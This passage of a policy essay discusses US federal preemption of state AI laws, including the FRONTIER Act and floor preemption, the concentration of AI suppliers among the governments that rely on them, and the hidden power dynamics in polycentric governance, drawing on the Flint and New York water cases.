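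State offices can also back each other up, because one may notice a danger in an incident report that a national regulator would miss. This advantage is smaller if the offices all trust the same experts, but it gives some value to what the draft's supporters called a patchwork.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a uniform national standard with duties that increase with a developer's size. The largest developers would face continuing assessments by licensed private verifiers, according to BillTrack50. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

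The FRONTIER Act would preempt new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the people and companies that use AI, and set conditions on their own purchases. The purchasing power could be important because a state that couldn't order a developer to accept an audit might still refuse to buy its models without one.

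On November 19, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption" in a summary of an updated bill. The federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This resembles the minimum standard in the two-region example, which did better than a uniform level.

Under a federal floor, someone has to judge which law is more protective, and the answer is sometimes unclear. For example, a state might require developers to publish every dangerous ability that testers find, which would help outside researchers but could also help attackers. If a federal agency made the final judgment, it could turn the floor back into a ceiling one case at a time. A court would be more independent but slower.

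American car rules offer another compromise. The Clean Air Act lets California ask for permission to set stricter emission standards than the federal ones, and other states may then copy them. Manufacturers therefore face two sets of standards at most. AI developers could probably manage that too. But the arrangement still depends on the federal government, and in June 2025, Congress and the president revoked several of California's permissions.

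As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a floor nor a ceiling. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. It will die when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement that the full text of the updated version would follow. Democrats will control both chambers in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith writes that the election could bring a federal standard but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain. President Trump could still veto a bill, and Axios reported in June, in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

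So far, the American safeguards have held fairly well. Senators of both parties rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, which fits Riker's view that local political ties protect a federation. The president also could not void state laws by himself. But Congress could still impose a ceiling with only one successful vote in each chamber and the president's signature, and the states could not veto it.

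### Many governments, few suppliers

Even if the states keep their laws, they may all depend on the same few companies to carry out their defense. Suppose three AI companies supply the models that defenders use, with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market. Economists sometimes summarize such a market by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. Here that is 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. The market would then be about as diverse as one split equally among 2.6 suppliers, even if ten thousand utilities had each chosen a supplier independently.

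Different levels of government may also rely on the same supplier. If a town, its state and the national agency each chose a supplier at random in proportion to those shares, the chance that all three chose different ones would be 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 18 percent. In the other 82 percent of cases, at least two levels would share a supplier. Real governments might overlap even more, because towns often copy their state's choices or buy through its contracts.

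A supplier in this position could gain control by raising its prices, refusing to serve a customer or changing how its model ranks threats. The change would reach every level of government that used the model, even though each would still have its own officials, elections and legal powers. A state could reduce this risk by choosing a different supplier from its towns, and towns could keep an open-weight model on their own machines as a backup. The backup might be less capable, but its developer couldn't switch it off.

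Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* concedes that no number of nested institutions can undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few laboratories. It is more hopeful about the organizations that decide how people use AI. A medical board can refuse to certify a practice that relies on unsafe tools, an insurer can charge that practice more, and a government buyer can require products to meet a professional standard. Developers would then have to satisfy many independent bodies instead of winning over one regulator.

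This is a good plan for AI in medicine, where the developer wants customers and the doctors know what can go wrong. It does little about a model that a developer keeps for its own use, because hospitals can't put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy it. Another problem, raised in a comment on the essay, is that the fishers and farmers Elinor Ostrom studied wanted to preserve a resource, whereas taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs. Bodies that check the developers would therefore need some outside checks themselves.

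The current trend in AI works against dispersed power. *All Watched Over* points out that the personal computer spread power in the 1970s because small, cheap machines took over work from large, expensive ones. AI has so far moved toward ever larger data centers that only a few organizations can afford. Barak worries that concentrated power could be the default, though he thinks people and legislatures can still choose otherwise. If the trend continues, governments that want rival suppliers may have to fund some of the competition or require developers to serve customers on equal terms.

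### Power behind the formal arrangement

Critics of polycentric governance say its complexity can hide who is in charge. Morrison, Adger and colleagues, in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, distinguish three kinds of power. Power by design, such as the right to pass laws or collect taxes, comes from formal rules. Pragmatic power belongs to the people who interpret the rules and carry them out. Framing power is the ability to shape how everyone else understands the problem.

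Environmental policy provides examples of each. The European Union's law on water quality sets a common goal for member states, but local officials sympathetic to farming have used their discretion to weaken its standards. In a United Nations program that pays developing countries to preserve forests, governments, local elites and foreign carbon traders have bypassed protections for indigenous communities and taken benefits meant for them. Morrison and colleagues chose three well-studied systems as illustrations, so their article can't show how common such abuses are, but it does show that adding centers of authority won't necessarily prevent them.

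All three kinds of power would exist in AI defense. A law might give a national office the formal power to suspend models, while the evaluator who decides what counts as a failed test would have the pragmatic power to determine when the office acts. Framing has already affected the American dispute over state AI laws. "Patchwork" makes differences between the laws sound like a defect, while "floor" makes them sound like extra protection. Saying a state law would be "federalized" sounds gentler than saying Congress would override it.

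Morrison and colleagues also warn that having many institutions can protect a system or help someone manipulate it unnoticed. Two systems may have the same number of decision-makers on paper while power is much more concentrated in one of them in practice. But Morrison and colleagues see some uses of power as beneficial. A powerful organization can coordinate others toward a shared goal, and new coalitions can expose abuses. A national agency that persuaded hundreds of utilities to secure their controllers would be exercising power in a way that most of the utilities' customers would welcome.

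American water systems with the same formal structure can work very differently. New York City gets most of its water from upstate land where people live and farm. In 1997, the city, the state, the federal government and upstate communities agreed that the city would pay to protect the land and keep the water clean. The agreement has let the city avoid spending billions of dollars on a filtration plant for most of its supply.

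Residents of Flint, Michigan, could also appeal to local, state and federal authorities, but their elected council had no power over the city's water during its lead crisis because the state had put an emergency manager in charge of the city's finances. In 2014, the city began drawing its water from the Flint River. Officials failed to require treatment to prevent pipe corrosion, and lead entered the water. When the city council voted in March 2015 to return to Detroit's water, the emergency manager rejected the vote. State officials insisted that the water was safe until outside researchers and a local pediatrician produced evidence that it was not.

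A polycentric system can also start well and decay. Morrison and colleagues describe drift, in which a system fails to adapt to a major change, and conversion, in which different goals replace its original ones. A treaty would have drifted if it kept a fixed computing threshold after developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. An incident office that came to put reassuring investors ahead of warning the public would be an example of conversion.

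The political scientist Michael McGinnis, who worked with Elinor Ostrom at Indiana University, has described several weaknesses that can develop in polycentric systems. Groups that start with more resources can keep shaping the rules in their favor. Reforms tend to be small, because large ones need agreement from too many centers. The system can also become so complicated that only well-funded organizations know how to use it. In AI defense, for example, a frontier developer could send lawyers to every state hearing, while a small town might struggle to follow one.

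McGinnis also worked with Elizabeth Baldwin, Andreas Thiel and Elke Kellner on how to study such changes. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin et al., 2023) proposes tracing how a system's setting affects its operations, how those operations affect results, and how the results feed back into the system. For AI defense, this would mean checking every few years whether towns had switched suppliers, whether states had refused a federal request, and what happened afterward to those that did. If no town or state had refused anything in ten years, they might have had no reason to, or they might have lost the ability. Regular exercises could help distinguish the two, for example by having each town run its defenses for a day without its main supplier.
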